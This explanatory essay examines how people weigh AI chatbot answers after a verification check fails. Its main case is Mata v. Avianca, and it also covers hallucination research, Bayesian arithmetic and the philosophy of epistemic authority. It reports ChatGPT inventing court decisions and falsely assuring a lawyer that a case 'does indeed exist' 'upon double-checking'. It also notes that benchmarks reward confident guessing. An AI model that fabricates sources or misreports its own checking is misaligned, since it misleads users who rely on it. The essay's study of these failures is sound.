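# How people allocate epistemic authority to AI when verification fails

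## What is epistemic authority, and how can a check on an AI fail?

A source has epistemic authority for a person who accepts its word over other evidence, including their own judgement. Patients grant this authority to doctors, and drivers grant it to satellite navigation. Many people now grant some of it to AI chatbots, which answer questions on almost any subject fluently but sometimes wrongly. The usual advice is to verify a chatbot's claim by comparing it with something else, such as a catalogue, a web page or one's own memory. That advice depends on people dropping a claim when they find a problem with it. They do not always do so, and a lawsuit over an injured knee left an unusually full record of one person who did not.

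### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the suit to federal court and then asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed a reason why the time limit had been paused, and Avianca's bankruptcy in the meantime looked like one.

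Steven Schwartz wrote the response. He had about thirty years' experience, all of it in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal decisions. As Judge Castel recounted in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and relatives, and took it for a "super search engine". He first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing. He later asked for case law, then specific holdings, then more cases. ChatGPT generated excerpts from decisions that no court had issued, and Schwartz quoted them in a filing of 1 March 2023. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading any of the cases.

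The most instructive of the invented decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court in 2019. Schwartz had only an excerpt. He testified that he looked for the full text and "couldn't find it". He explained that ChatGPT must have found the case somewhere, and that perhaps it was unpublished, had been appealed, or was hard to access. Castel could not tell from this testimony whether Schwartz searched before the March filing or only before a second one in April. Either way, Schwartz made a submission knowing that he could not find the case, and he did not tell the court.

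Other people's searches failed too. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cited cases, and listed seven of them in quotation marks. The court searched for the cases itself, also without success, and ordered copies in April. Schwartz admitted that he understood why the court wanted them. The firm then submitted excerpts of every decision except *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which it said it could not locate. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, examined the docket and noticed that several of these "copies" were screenshots of ChatGPT, with a button from its interface still visible.

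Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His affidavit of May 2023 presented the exchange as the chatbot's assurance that its cases were reliable, which strongly suggested that he had asked before one of the filings. His June declaration said that he asked after the judge's order of 4 May threatening sanctions, and that by then he already suspected the answer was false. The record therefore does not establish that he cited the case because ChatGPT had told him it was real.

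On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith through "conscious avoidance", a legal term for knowing that a fact is highly probable and taking care not to confirm it. Schwartz said he simply could not imagine a website making up cases, but he was facing sanctions, so his testimony is weak evidence for this more innocent explanation. Willison also had doubts. In late May he found it surprisingly hard to make ChatGPT expand *Varghese* into a full opinion without triggering obvious warnings, though the software may have changed since the spring. The case does firmly establish that Schwartz searched, found nothing, said nothing about it and kept using the claim.

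### How a language model invents a reference

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which, and that builds an answer by adding one likely piece of text after another. Lyon's *Fake Cases Real Consequences* (2023) calls the version OpenAI released three months before the March filing "an early demo". The 2023 model that Schwartz used had no access to a database of court decisions. Such a program can easily imitate a legal citation because the format is rigid: two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page, a court and a year. It can fill every slot using patterns in its training text, and no step compares the result with the actual volume.

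A hallucination is a plausible statement or reference that an AI has made up. Hallucinations are more common on subjects that the training text rarely covers, such as obscure court rulings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models seldom err on facts that many documents repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. It links errors on arbitrary facts to the "singleton rate", the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from a statistical method of Alan Turing's, which is based on the observation that if many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that do not appear at all.

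Incentives make the problem worse because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the standard tests of language models penalise abstention and reward guessing. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who tune their models to such tests therefore end up with models that guess confidently.

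*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) starts from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who examined citations on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of them and GPT-4 18%. The fabricated citations always named a real journal, and they were more likely than the genuine ones to include a hyperlink (18% against 5%). Obscurity mattered here too. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes work on mental health in which a later model, GPT-4o, fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders.

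Many chatbots can now search the web, which the Mata lawyer's could not, but they can still fabricate citations. *GhostCite* (2026) compared 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of their citations were invalid, depending on the model. Online search did not consistently help. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* also found fabricated citations from models with web access. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these tests, so the percentages mainly show how widely the tested models varied.

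*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, title, year or other details. It cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in papers from a leading machine-learning conference, which found that 66 were total fabrications and the rest had some connection to a real work. A reader who searches for a garbled reference and finds nothing may therefore be looking for a work that exists.

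### Two meanings of "verification failed"

Verification can fail in two ways that call for different responses. The claim may fail the check, which gives the person a warning, and they must decide what to make of it. Or the check may miss an error, so a false claim seems fine and the person has good reason to accept it. Schwartz was in both situations in the same case.

The forms of failed check that matter most are these:

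- An empty search returns nothing. Schwartz's hunt for the full text of *Varghese* is the model example.
- Contrary evidence is more pointed, since the search turns up something that conflicts with the claim. Avianca's lawyers looked up the docket numbers printed on the supposed opinions and got different cases. The page where *Varghese* should have been belongs to a case called *J.D. v. Azar*.
- A mismatch with memory needs no search at all. The AI's answer conflicts with what the person remembers. Schwartz had little to remember, having never practised in federal court. An aviation lawyer might have recalled that the real *Zicherman* is a Supreme Court decision of 1996 about something else.
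- A circular check asks the same AI to confirm its own claim. It adds little or no independent evidence.
- A search can also confirm a falsehood, usually because it tests the wrong thing.

A claim fails a check when a search finds nothing, when other evidence contradicts it, or when it conflicts with what the person remembers. A check can also miss an error, either because it is circular or because a search confirms the false claim.

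An empty search is the hardest result to interpret, because its weight depends on where one looked. Suppose a database holds a share *c* of all real cases and no invented ones. An empty search then multiplies the odds that the case is real by 1 − *c*. If the odds start even and the database holds half of all real cases, they fall to one to two, which is only weak evidence against the case. If it holds 99% of them, the odds fall to one to a hundred. Schwartz's excuse was in effect that *c* was small, and for his Fastcase account it may have been. But *Varghese* had a citation to the Federal Reporter, a series of published decisions, so "unpublished" was never a good explanation. Schwartz also knew of free websites that would display a reported decision from its citation. Lee's live account of the hearing, *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*, reports that the judge pressed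 him on this point and that Schwartz said he was unfamiliar with federal cases.

An empty search result can also be evidence against the claim (there is no such case), the source (the chatbot invents cases) or the search tool (Fastcase does not have the case). The result alone does not show which explanation is right. Schwartz, by his own account, blamed the search tool and did not change his opinion of ChatGPT.

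The circular check provided almost no evidence because ChatGPT would have given much the same reply whether or not the *Varghese* case existed. ChatGPT described its reply as coming "upon double-checking", but Willison points out that the program had no means of double-checking anything. He guesses that the training data contain a great many conversations in which someone asks "are you sure?" and gets a yes, which makes a yes the likely continuation.

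Searches that seem to confirm falsehoods are easy to underrate. Lee reports Schwartz as saying "I looked up the judge". The judge named as the author of *Varghese* exists and sits on that appeals court, so the lookup succeeded without showing that the case was real. Schwartz also authenticated two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase. This showed that the cases existed, but not that they helped his client, and Castel found that almost none of the genuine authorities in the filing supported the points for which Schwartz had cited them. The two hits may have made the other case names look more credible to him, but nobody asked him about this.

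Invented references can now appear in peer-reviewed papers too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that an audit of 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences found hallucinated references in 295 of them. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. A person who searches for one of the invented titles could well find it in the reference list of one of these papers.

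### Authority as a ranking and as a reason

Psychologists and philosophers both use the term "epistemic authority", for related but different things.

In psychology, the term "epistemic authority" comes from Arie Kruglanski, who introduced it in 1989 as part of a theory of how ordinary people form beliefs. A source's epistemic authority is how inclined a person is to treat it as valid and beyond question. Sources include other people, magazines and the internet, as well as the self, since everyone has some view of their own expertise in a given domain. People in effect rank these sources, and one ranked high enough can override the others and determine what a person thinks and does. The account is purely descriptive, so a source can have great epistemic authority for someone without deserving it.

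It fits Schwartz rather well. He had good reason to rank himself low on a federal question about a treaty he had never worked with, and he ranked ChatGPT high because he mistakenly thought it was a search engine. When his search found nothing, those rankings would have led him to doubt his own searching before he doubted the chatbot. This is an inference from what he said and did, since nobody measured his rankings.

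The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives a normative account of epistemic authority, modelled on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. As she summarises it in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), to take someone as an epistemic authority is to treat the fact that they believe something as a reason to believe it oneself, and as a reason that replaces one's other reasons rather than being weighed with them. She calls this pre-emption. It is justified by a conscientious judgement that one is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out alone. Baril's review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* points out a further condition. The reason does not depend on the content of the belief, so if the authority had believed the opposite, one would have had reason to believe that instead.

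None of this requires the authority to be a person. Baril notes that Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority even if no one has shown it to be an expert. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems qualify but sees a special danger in them because they lack markers of failure, such as the hesitation or doubt a human expert may show when out of their depth. The *Varghese* excerpts only partly support this view. They contained no hesitation, but Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish" and the plaintiff's name changed partway through, so a close reader who knew the field could have spotted the failure.

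Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons or only outweigh them. On either view, it is possible to tell which source a person gives more authority only when the sources disagree. If someone accepts an AI's answer and finds the same answer in the encyclopaedia, that doesn't show which of the two they rank higher.

### Scepticism, verification, reliance and trust

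Most research on failed checks looks only at what a person does afterwards, which is the last of several steps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review published in June, separates these steps. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking the response against one or more other sources. It has two layers, attempting the check and detecting the error, since a person may do the first without the second. Reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision. Trust is an attitude towards the system, whereas reliance is behaviour, so people can rely on a tool they do not much trust, for example when a deadline is close.

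These can occur independently. A user may suspect an answer and use it anyway, or reject a correct answer without checking it. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two sources of scepticism. People may doubt an answer because it looks implausible, contradicts itself or conflicts with what they know. They may also doubt it because of the type of content, for example if they have learned that chatbots tend to get citations and numbers wrong. Schwartz says he had no idea that ChatGPT could invent a case, so he would have had no reason for the second kind of doubt, and his inexperience in federal law made the first much less likely.

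The two lawyers are classified differently under this scheme. LoDuca was not sceptical, verified nothing and relied completely on Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, and only through him on ChatGPT. Schwartz attempted verification, though perhaps without scepticism, since he describes looking for *Varghese* in order to read the rest of it. His search did not lead him to detect the error, so under the definition it was a failed attempt. Yet the search returned what a good check on a fake case should return, and he misinterpreted the result. The two-layer definition therefore groups him with someone whose search wrongly confirmed the claim. Distinguishing between them requires recording what the check returned separately from what the person concluded.

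Hardly any study has that. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies of people using AI that could be wrong, and classify all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification, two as examining scepticism and none as examining all three. A typical experiment gives people some wrong answers from an AI and measures how often they accept them, a rate that researchers call overreliance. This rate doesn't distinguish participants who never looked anything up from those who looked, found nothing and accepted the answer anyway.

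## When is it reasonable to side with the AI after a failed check?

A reader who searches for a reference an AI gave and finds nothing may still be reasonable to believe it exists. Catalogues have gaps, people search badly, and an AI that is nearly always right deserves some benefit of the doubt. How much depends on how likely the claim was to be true before the check, and on how much more often the check would fail for a false claim than for a true one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

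### The arithmetic of a failed check

Suppose that 90% of the works a chatbot cites on some subject are real, and that a reader's search would find 80% of the real ones and none of the invented ones. Out of 100 citations, the search would find nothing for 18 of the 90 real works and all 10 invented ones, so 18 of the 28 empty searches would be for works that exist. An empty search therefore lowers the chance that a given work is real from 90% to 18/28, or about 64%. The reader should be a good deal less confident, but the work is still more likely to exist than not.

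A second empty search of the same quality lowers the chance to about 26% if it is independent of the first. Two websites that draw on the same database have the same gaps, so searching the second adds no evidence.

The starting confidence matters as much as the search. Someone who is 99% sure that a source the AI cited is real should still be about 95% sure after one empty search, and it takes three to bring the chance below one half. If they have good grounds for trusting the AI that much, they should suspect the search first. If they start out certain, no number of empty searches should change their mind, because Bayes' rule can only multiply the odds that the AI invented the source, and those odds start at zero. The lawyer in Mata v. Avianca was in this position if he testified truthfully. Blaming the search tool was logical given his certainty, but he was wrong to be certain.

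A weak searcher also has less reason to change their mind. If a novice would find only 30% of real works, an empty search should lower their confidence that a work exists from 90% to just 86%. A garbled title similarly makes an empty search weaker evidence.

Contrary evidence usually counts for more than an empty search. A reader might turn to the volume and page that the chatbot gave and find a different case there. If chatbots gave a wrong page number for only 1% of the real cases they cite, this discovery would lower the chance that the case is real from 90% to about 8%. But chatbots do garble the details of real works. If they did so for 20% of the real cases they cite, finding the wrong case on the page would be no stronger evidence than the empty search.

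The same reasoning applies when an AI's answer conflicts with a person's memory, which serves as the second source. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, the person's memory is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 69% of the time, so the person should side with it. If the person's memory for this subject is right 95% of the time, the AI is right in only about 32% of the disagreements.

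Asking the chatbot whether a work it cited is real is a circular check, and it may not change the probability that the work exists. If the chatbot would answer yes for real and invented works alike, a reader who was 90% confident should stay at 90%, and one who has dropped to 64% after a search found nothing should stay at 64%. Even if the chatbot answered no for one in ten invented works, a yes would only raise 90% to 91%.

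Chatbots respond to doubt in very different ways. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 2,310 scripted challenges, such as "That's completely false", to each of 14 models. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim outright in 0.8% of replies, the lowest rate, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%, the highest. Apologies were a poor sign of retreat, since the model kept its claim in 59% of the replies that contained one. A retreat is informative only if models retreat mainly when they are wrong, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Laban and others in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?" and became less accurate on average.

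A failed check on one citation is also evidence about the chatbot's other citations. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that 99% of a chatbot's references are real, and a 20% chance that only half are. Any one reference is then about 89% likely to be real. If one turns out to be invented, the pessimistic view becomes much more likely than the optimistic one, and the chance that each unchecked reference is real drops to about 54%.

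Whether to believe a claim and whether to use it are separate questions. If citing an invented case does nine times as much harm as citing a real one does good, a lawyer should only cite cases that are more than 90% likely to be real. A case that is 64% likely to be real may well exist, but the lawyer should search again before citing it in a court filing.

### Sensitivity and general caution

Experimenters can rarely tell what probability each participant had in mind, so they compare acceptance rates over many answers. A chatbot's users might accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Design A, perhaps a stern warning, lowers those rates to 70% and 40%, while design B lowers only the rate for wrong answers, to 40%. Both designs cut overreliance by 20 points, so they would look the same in a study that used only wrong answers. But design A makes users warier of all answers,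 while design B makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Psychologists separate these effects with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. In this model, each answer seems convincing to the user to some degree, and the user accepts any answer above a personal cut-off. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong answers are more convincing than some right ones. If the impressions from right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations. The formula is d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted), where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the baseline this gives 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. Users who only raise their cut-off keep the same d′.

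The table also shows the share of sound decisions, which are right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. The "caution alone" row describes baseline users who raise their cut-off until they accept only 40% of wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Sound decisions if 50% of answers are right | Sound decisions if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 65% | 80% |
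| Caution alone | 78% | 40% | 1.03 | 69% | 74% |
| Design A | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | 65% | 68% |
| Design B | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | 75% | 84% |

In an experiment where half the AI's answers are wrong, design A makes no difference to the share of sound decisions, and caution alone looks like a modest improvement. When the AI is right 80% of the time, design A lowers that share by 12 points and caution alone lowers it by 6. Design A loses 20 points on right answers and gains 20 on wrong ones, so the effects cancel out only when right and wrong answers are equally common. General distrust can therefore look harmless, or even useful, in an experiment but do harm in actual use. Design B raises the share of sound decisions in both settings.

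Counting sound decisions weights the two kinds of error equally, though one is often worse than the other. If a fraction *p* of the AI's answers are right, design A beats the baseline when accepting a wrong answer does more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That threshold is four times if 80% of the answers are right and nineteen times if 95% are. Accepting a wrong answer might sometimes be that much worse in medicine or law, but a designer who adds a blanket warning is assuming that it is.

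The same arithmetic complicates the case for careful judgement. A user who accepts everything makes sound decisions as often as the AI is right. When the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting everything does as well as the baseline, and above about 86% it does better than even design B, provided the two errors are equally bad. Some philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about human experts.

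### Does an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Zagzebski holds that people should defer to an authority instead of weighing its opinion against their own. She draws on Raz's "track record argument", which Lackey (2018) sets out in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* in order to attack it. According to the argument, people who make up their own minds first and then give some extra weight to the authority's opinion will still sometimes overrule it. When they do, they make as many mistakes as they always did, so they would do better to follow the authority every time. Zagzebski also appeals to experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if their bets are unrelated to the flashes.

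Taken strictly, this view makes checking pointless. A reader who treats a chatbot as an authority on case law, and then finds no trace of a case it cited, has a reason to doubt the chatbot. But on this view, the chatbot's word has replaced the reader's own reasons. Zagzebski explains that those reasons still exist, but the reader may not weigh them against the chatbot's word. Neither a failed search nor a successful one should then change what the reader believes.

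Zagzebski allows one exception to deferring to an authority. If a doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you would trust your belief that this is wrong more than your belief that the doctor is a good guide, so you would stop treating the doctor as an authority. An empty search could end a chatbot's authority in the same way, but on her account it could not merely lower the reader's confidence from 90% to 64% and lead them to look elsewhere.

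Lackey replies that this way out still involves weighing, since the patient has to compare the doctor's instruction with everything else they know. She also thinks the track record argument fails even when judged only by how often people are right. Someone who always lets an expert's word outweigh their own reasons will be right as often as someone who replaces their reasons with it. And people can do better than always following the authority, for example by following it except when they know it is wrong.

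Following an AI only when unsure can be more accurate than always following it. Suppose a person is right on 98% of the half of the questions they feel sure about and 62% of the other half, which averages 80%, while an AI is right on 90% of each half. Always following the AI gives 90%, and following it only when unsure gives 94%. Raz's argument explicitly assumes that no other relevant information is available, so it does not cover a person who can tell when their own judgement is good or one who has just run a search.

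Lackey proposes that people treat all experts as advisors rather than authorities, weighing their testimony with the rest of the evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses. An advisor must be able to answer a challenge. In one of her examples, an oncologist who has not seen the scans tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on a colleague's brief word. Lackey grants that the oncologist may know the diagnosis but says she is not in a position to assert it flatly, because she could not answer the patient's questions. A chatbot also fails this test if it only repeats that the case exists after a search finds no record of it, and unlike the oncologist, it has no competent colleague's word to rely on.

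Christoph Jäger accepts in his handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* (2022) that replacing one's own reasons may be appropriate for someone who is clueless and knows the authority to be highly reliable. He objects to making this a general rule, because authorities are not omniscient and a layperson may have a good reason that the authority never considered.

Jäger discusses a case much like an empty search. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson who looks up on a clear evening cannot see it. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend pre-emption, concede that the layperson may now weigh the evidence. They say the question is no longer within the astronomer's field of expertise, because the layperson can simply look, and looking is at least as good as the astronomer's method. Jäger points out that the layperson would use the same method if the comet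 did appear. The astronomer would then lose authority by being right, which is absurd.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that pre-emption, which has people set aside their own reasons in favor of an authority's view, does especially badly when the person and the authority already agree. Suppose a lawyer remembers a case and then sees a chatbot cite it. If the memory and the citation are at all independent, together they are better evidence that the case exists than the citation alone, but pre-emption would have the lawyer set the memory aside.

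The most defensible version of pre-emption is a narrow one. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert's judgement displaces a layperson's reasons only if they belong to the expert's field and, as far as the layperson can tell, the expert has already considered them. Weighing those reasons again would count them twice. New evidence still counts, and so does evidence from outside the field, such as the fact that most other experts disagree. If a calculator displays 2 + 2 = 5, people may reject the result because they know what mathematicians think, or because calculators have no advantage over them on such an easy sum.

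On this version, an empty search still counts against the AI's answer, at least when the AI is a chatbot that never consulted the catalogue. A clash with something the user half remembers from a textbook may not count, because if the AI really is superior in that field, its answer probably reflects the textbook already. Grundmann also gives no weight to the bare feeling that an answer is absurd. His example is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. About 85% of people stay put, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. It would be a mistake to reject an AI's advice to switch because it felt wrong.

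Lange prefers weighing, and turns it into a rule for AI. Users should defer by default to a system that has earned it, but withhold or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has an independent reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

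An empty search is a reason of the last kind, but the rule does not specify how much it should count. A reader who starts from 99% should usually reconsider but still side with the AI. Lange expects few current systems to qualify easily for deference by default.

### Is a chatbot the kind of source that can be an authority?

Rico Hauswald argues in a 2025 article, *Artificial Epistemic Authorities*, that an AI can be an authority in a functional sense. As Alnasser and colleagues summarise the argument, people's relations with AI show the same asymmetries of knowledge, opacity and deference as their relations with human authorities. On such a view, the source must be in a better position to supply reliable knowledge, but it need not have beliefs. Hauswald's earlier work suggests that this kind of authority does not justify ignoring failed checks. Jäger lists him with Lackey among the critics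 who hold that pre-emption is never appropriate. Someone can therefore accept that a chatbot is an authority and still give full weight to a search that finds nothing.

Jäger also distinguishes accounts on which a source is an authority for anyone who believes it is superior from accounts that require it to actually be superior. ChatGPT was an authority on federal case law for the Mata lawyer only if his belief was enough. If actual superiority is necessary, repeated failed checks may show that the source was never an authority.

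Others deny that a language model can be an authority. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, rejects Hauswald's view partly because language models cannot take responsibility for what they produce. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise. Neither objection changes how much a failed check should count. A thermometer cannot take responsibility either, yet people reasonably trust a good one over their own sense of the temperature. Responsibility may still affect how much to trust a source before the check, since a human researcher who invents references risks a career.

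The examples above assumed that a user knows roughly how often a chatbot is right and can use that as the starting probability. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) doubts that there is any such figure to know, because the error rate varies with the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers may change the software between conversations. He also reviews five methods that people use to assess claims they find online, and argues that most of them fail with chatbots.

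He thinks reputation doesn't help, because a chatbot only models how people write and has no separate model of the world. An expert style is normally a fair sign of knowledge, since people tend to acquire the two together, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Lackey suggests that laypeople who cannot tell which expert is right can still judge who explains things clearly and responds to their concerns with an open mind. Her suggestion has the same problem, because a chatbot can appear to do both while being wrong.

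Although an absurd answer is a reason to doubt the chatbot, a plausible one is little reason to believe it, because the chatbot presents guesses and assertions in the same way.

The fourth method is to test a source on what one already knows and then trust it a little further. Magnus tried this with ChatGPT on inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and got pretty good answers. He then asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea with a label that few papers use. One reply credited it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, getting two of the three names in the label wrong. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did, but a chatbot's good answers to familiar questions are weak evidence that it will get the next obscure one right.

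On an obscure subject, a chatbot's references are less likely to be real, but a search is also more likely to miss the real ones. If 60% of the references are real and the search finds half of those, a search that finds nothing leaves a 43% chance that the work exists. It is then more reasonable to side against the chatbot, even though the search is much weaker than in the first example.

The last of the five methods is to consult several sources, and Magnus notes that asking one chatbot several times, or asking several chatbots, is little better than asking once. His claim that a chatbot has only words to draw on best fits the software of 2023 and 2024, when he was writing. A model that queries a legal database before it answers has more to draw on. But if the user then searches the same database, that check is less independent than it looks, because the model has already done part of it.

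Magnus asks why anyone who will also consult traditional sources should bother with the chatbot. For references, a decent answer is that finding a relevant case in a large database can take hours, whereas looking one up by its citation takes about a minute. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time can therefore save a lawyer a lot of work, provided the lawyer doesn't use the cases that can't be found.

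## Do people treat an AI as a memory partner?

How much someone should trust a chatbot after a failed check depends on how often it is right about the subject. People make the same estimate about each other when they decide which colleague to ask about tax law and whether to believe the answer. In the 1980s the social psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people who live or work together handle this by dividing up what they need to remember, an arrangement he called transactive memory. Each partner keeps track of who knows what and consults the other when needed. Some researchers think that people now treat search engines and chatbots as partners of this kind. If so, many users will know little that they can check a chatbot's answer against, because they have left that subject to the chatbot.

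### How partners divide the remembering

Someone who doesn't know where the candles are can still find them in a blackout by asking a partner who does. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compare such couples to computers with separate memories. The computers can share what they hold if each stores a short directory of the other's contents. People likewise need only a rough idea of what their partner knows in detail.

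Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, names three processes that a transactive memory system needs. Directory updating means learning who knows what. Information allocation means giving each new item to the person responsible for that kind of information. Retrieval coordination means planning whom to ask. If one partner in a household pays the bills, the other can hand over a letter from the bank, forget what it said, and ask about it later.

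Partners build their directories of who knows what in several ways. With strangers, they start from stereotypes about age or sex. Later they may agree that one of them will be responsible for a subject, or they may infer expertise from interests, assuming, for example, that someone who likes the zoo probably knows about animals. People who notice that they know nothing about a subject will assume that almost anyone else knows more. Partners also defer to whoever had access to the information. If one partner took the call about Saturday's party, the other assumes that they know the details. Schwartz, the lawyer in Mata v. Avianca, had the last two reasons to defer to ChatGPT, though he was wrong about what it could access.

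Wegner and colleagues tested the theory on 59 dating couples. They kept some couples together and paired the members of the others with strangers of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences on seven subjects, such as food, history and television, without talking, and expected to be tested together. The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which subjects. Everyone then wrote down, alone, what they remembered. Without instructions, couples remembered an average of 31.4 items between them and strangers 27.6. With instructions, couples remembered 23.8 and strangers 30.1.

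The drop suggests that the couples already had a tacit division of labour, and that the imposed one disrupted it. Couples also agreed on which partner knew more for 5.5 of the seven subjects, compared with 4.0 for pairs of strangers and 3.5 by chance. But the couples' advantage without instructions was small and only just significant. Their memories also did not overlap detectably less than the strangers', so the experiment does not show that people neglect what they expect their partner to remember, which is the part of the theory that matters most for computers.

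Directories of who knows what often start out wrong and improve with use. Peltokorpi (2023), in *A transactive memory perspective of group learning*, explains that group members revise their view of each other's expertise as they work together and see how well each person does. Indirect evidence, such as what a friend says about someone, is more prone to error and exaggeration. A group that relies on stereotypes may ignore its real expert and treat someone else as responsible for a subject they know little about.

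### Why the directory fails with a chatbot

A colleague who knows nothing about shipping law will usually say so or send the questioner to someone else, but a chatbot answers questions on shipping law, football and kidney disease in the same confident style. A user may therefore assume it knows everything instead of judging its knowledge of each subject separately. Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026), in *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, note that the psychologist Ward made a similar point about the internet in 2013. He called it a "supernormal stimulus" because people look for memory partners who are efficient, easy to reach and expert, and the internet seems to be all three.

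Users can correct the entry only from errors they notice, and they notice a smaller share of errors on subjects they know less about. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong on a subject the user knows well and 30% wrong on one they don't. If the user spots half of the errors on the familiar subject and one in twenty on the unfamiliar one, they will notice an error in 1% of the familiar answers and 1.5% of the unfamiliar ones, so the chatbot will seem about equally good at both.

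Transactive memory also assumes that the partner will still have the information later. A language model generates a new answer each time, so the next one may differ. A fact that a user types into a chat also does not normally become part of the model. It stays in the chat log, or in notes if the product keeps them, and may not be used in a later conversation.

### The Google effect

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner published *Google Effects on Memory* in *Science*. The paper reported four experiments and made the idea of the computer as a memory partner famous.

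In one experiment, Sparrow and colleagues tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Students answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. While holding a six-digit number in mind, they then pressed a key to indicate whether each word they saw was red or blue. A word that is already on someone's mind tends to distract them from its colour. The students responded more slowly to words such as "Google" than to words such as "Target", especially after hard questions. The researchers concluded that not knowing an answer had made the students think of looking it up.

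The other experiments tested memory. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed it would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected erasure later recalled more, and telling people to remember the statements made no difference. In another, the computer announced after each statement whether it had saved or erased it, and people were best at recognising the statements they thought were erased. The remaining experiment assigned each statement to a folder with a bland name such as "Facts". When people later tried to recall the statements and then the folders, they remembered the folders better.

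The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, pointed out that the study did not involve the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect, so the saving experiments don't show an effect specific to search engines. This is hardly an objection to Wegner's theory, which began with people relying on each other.

### Which findings have held up?

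The colour-naming result did not replicate when Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment for a 2018 project that reran 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives p-values of 0.26 for the first round of data and 0.45 for both rounds together, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Sparrow objected that the replication showed each word too often, asked for the six-digit number only at the end of each block, and used computer terms from 2006 that had become obsolete.

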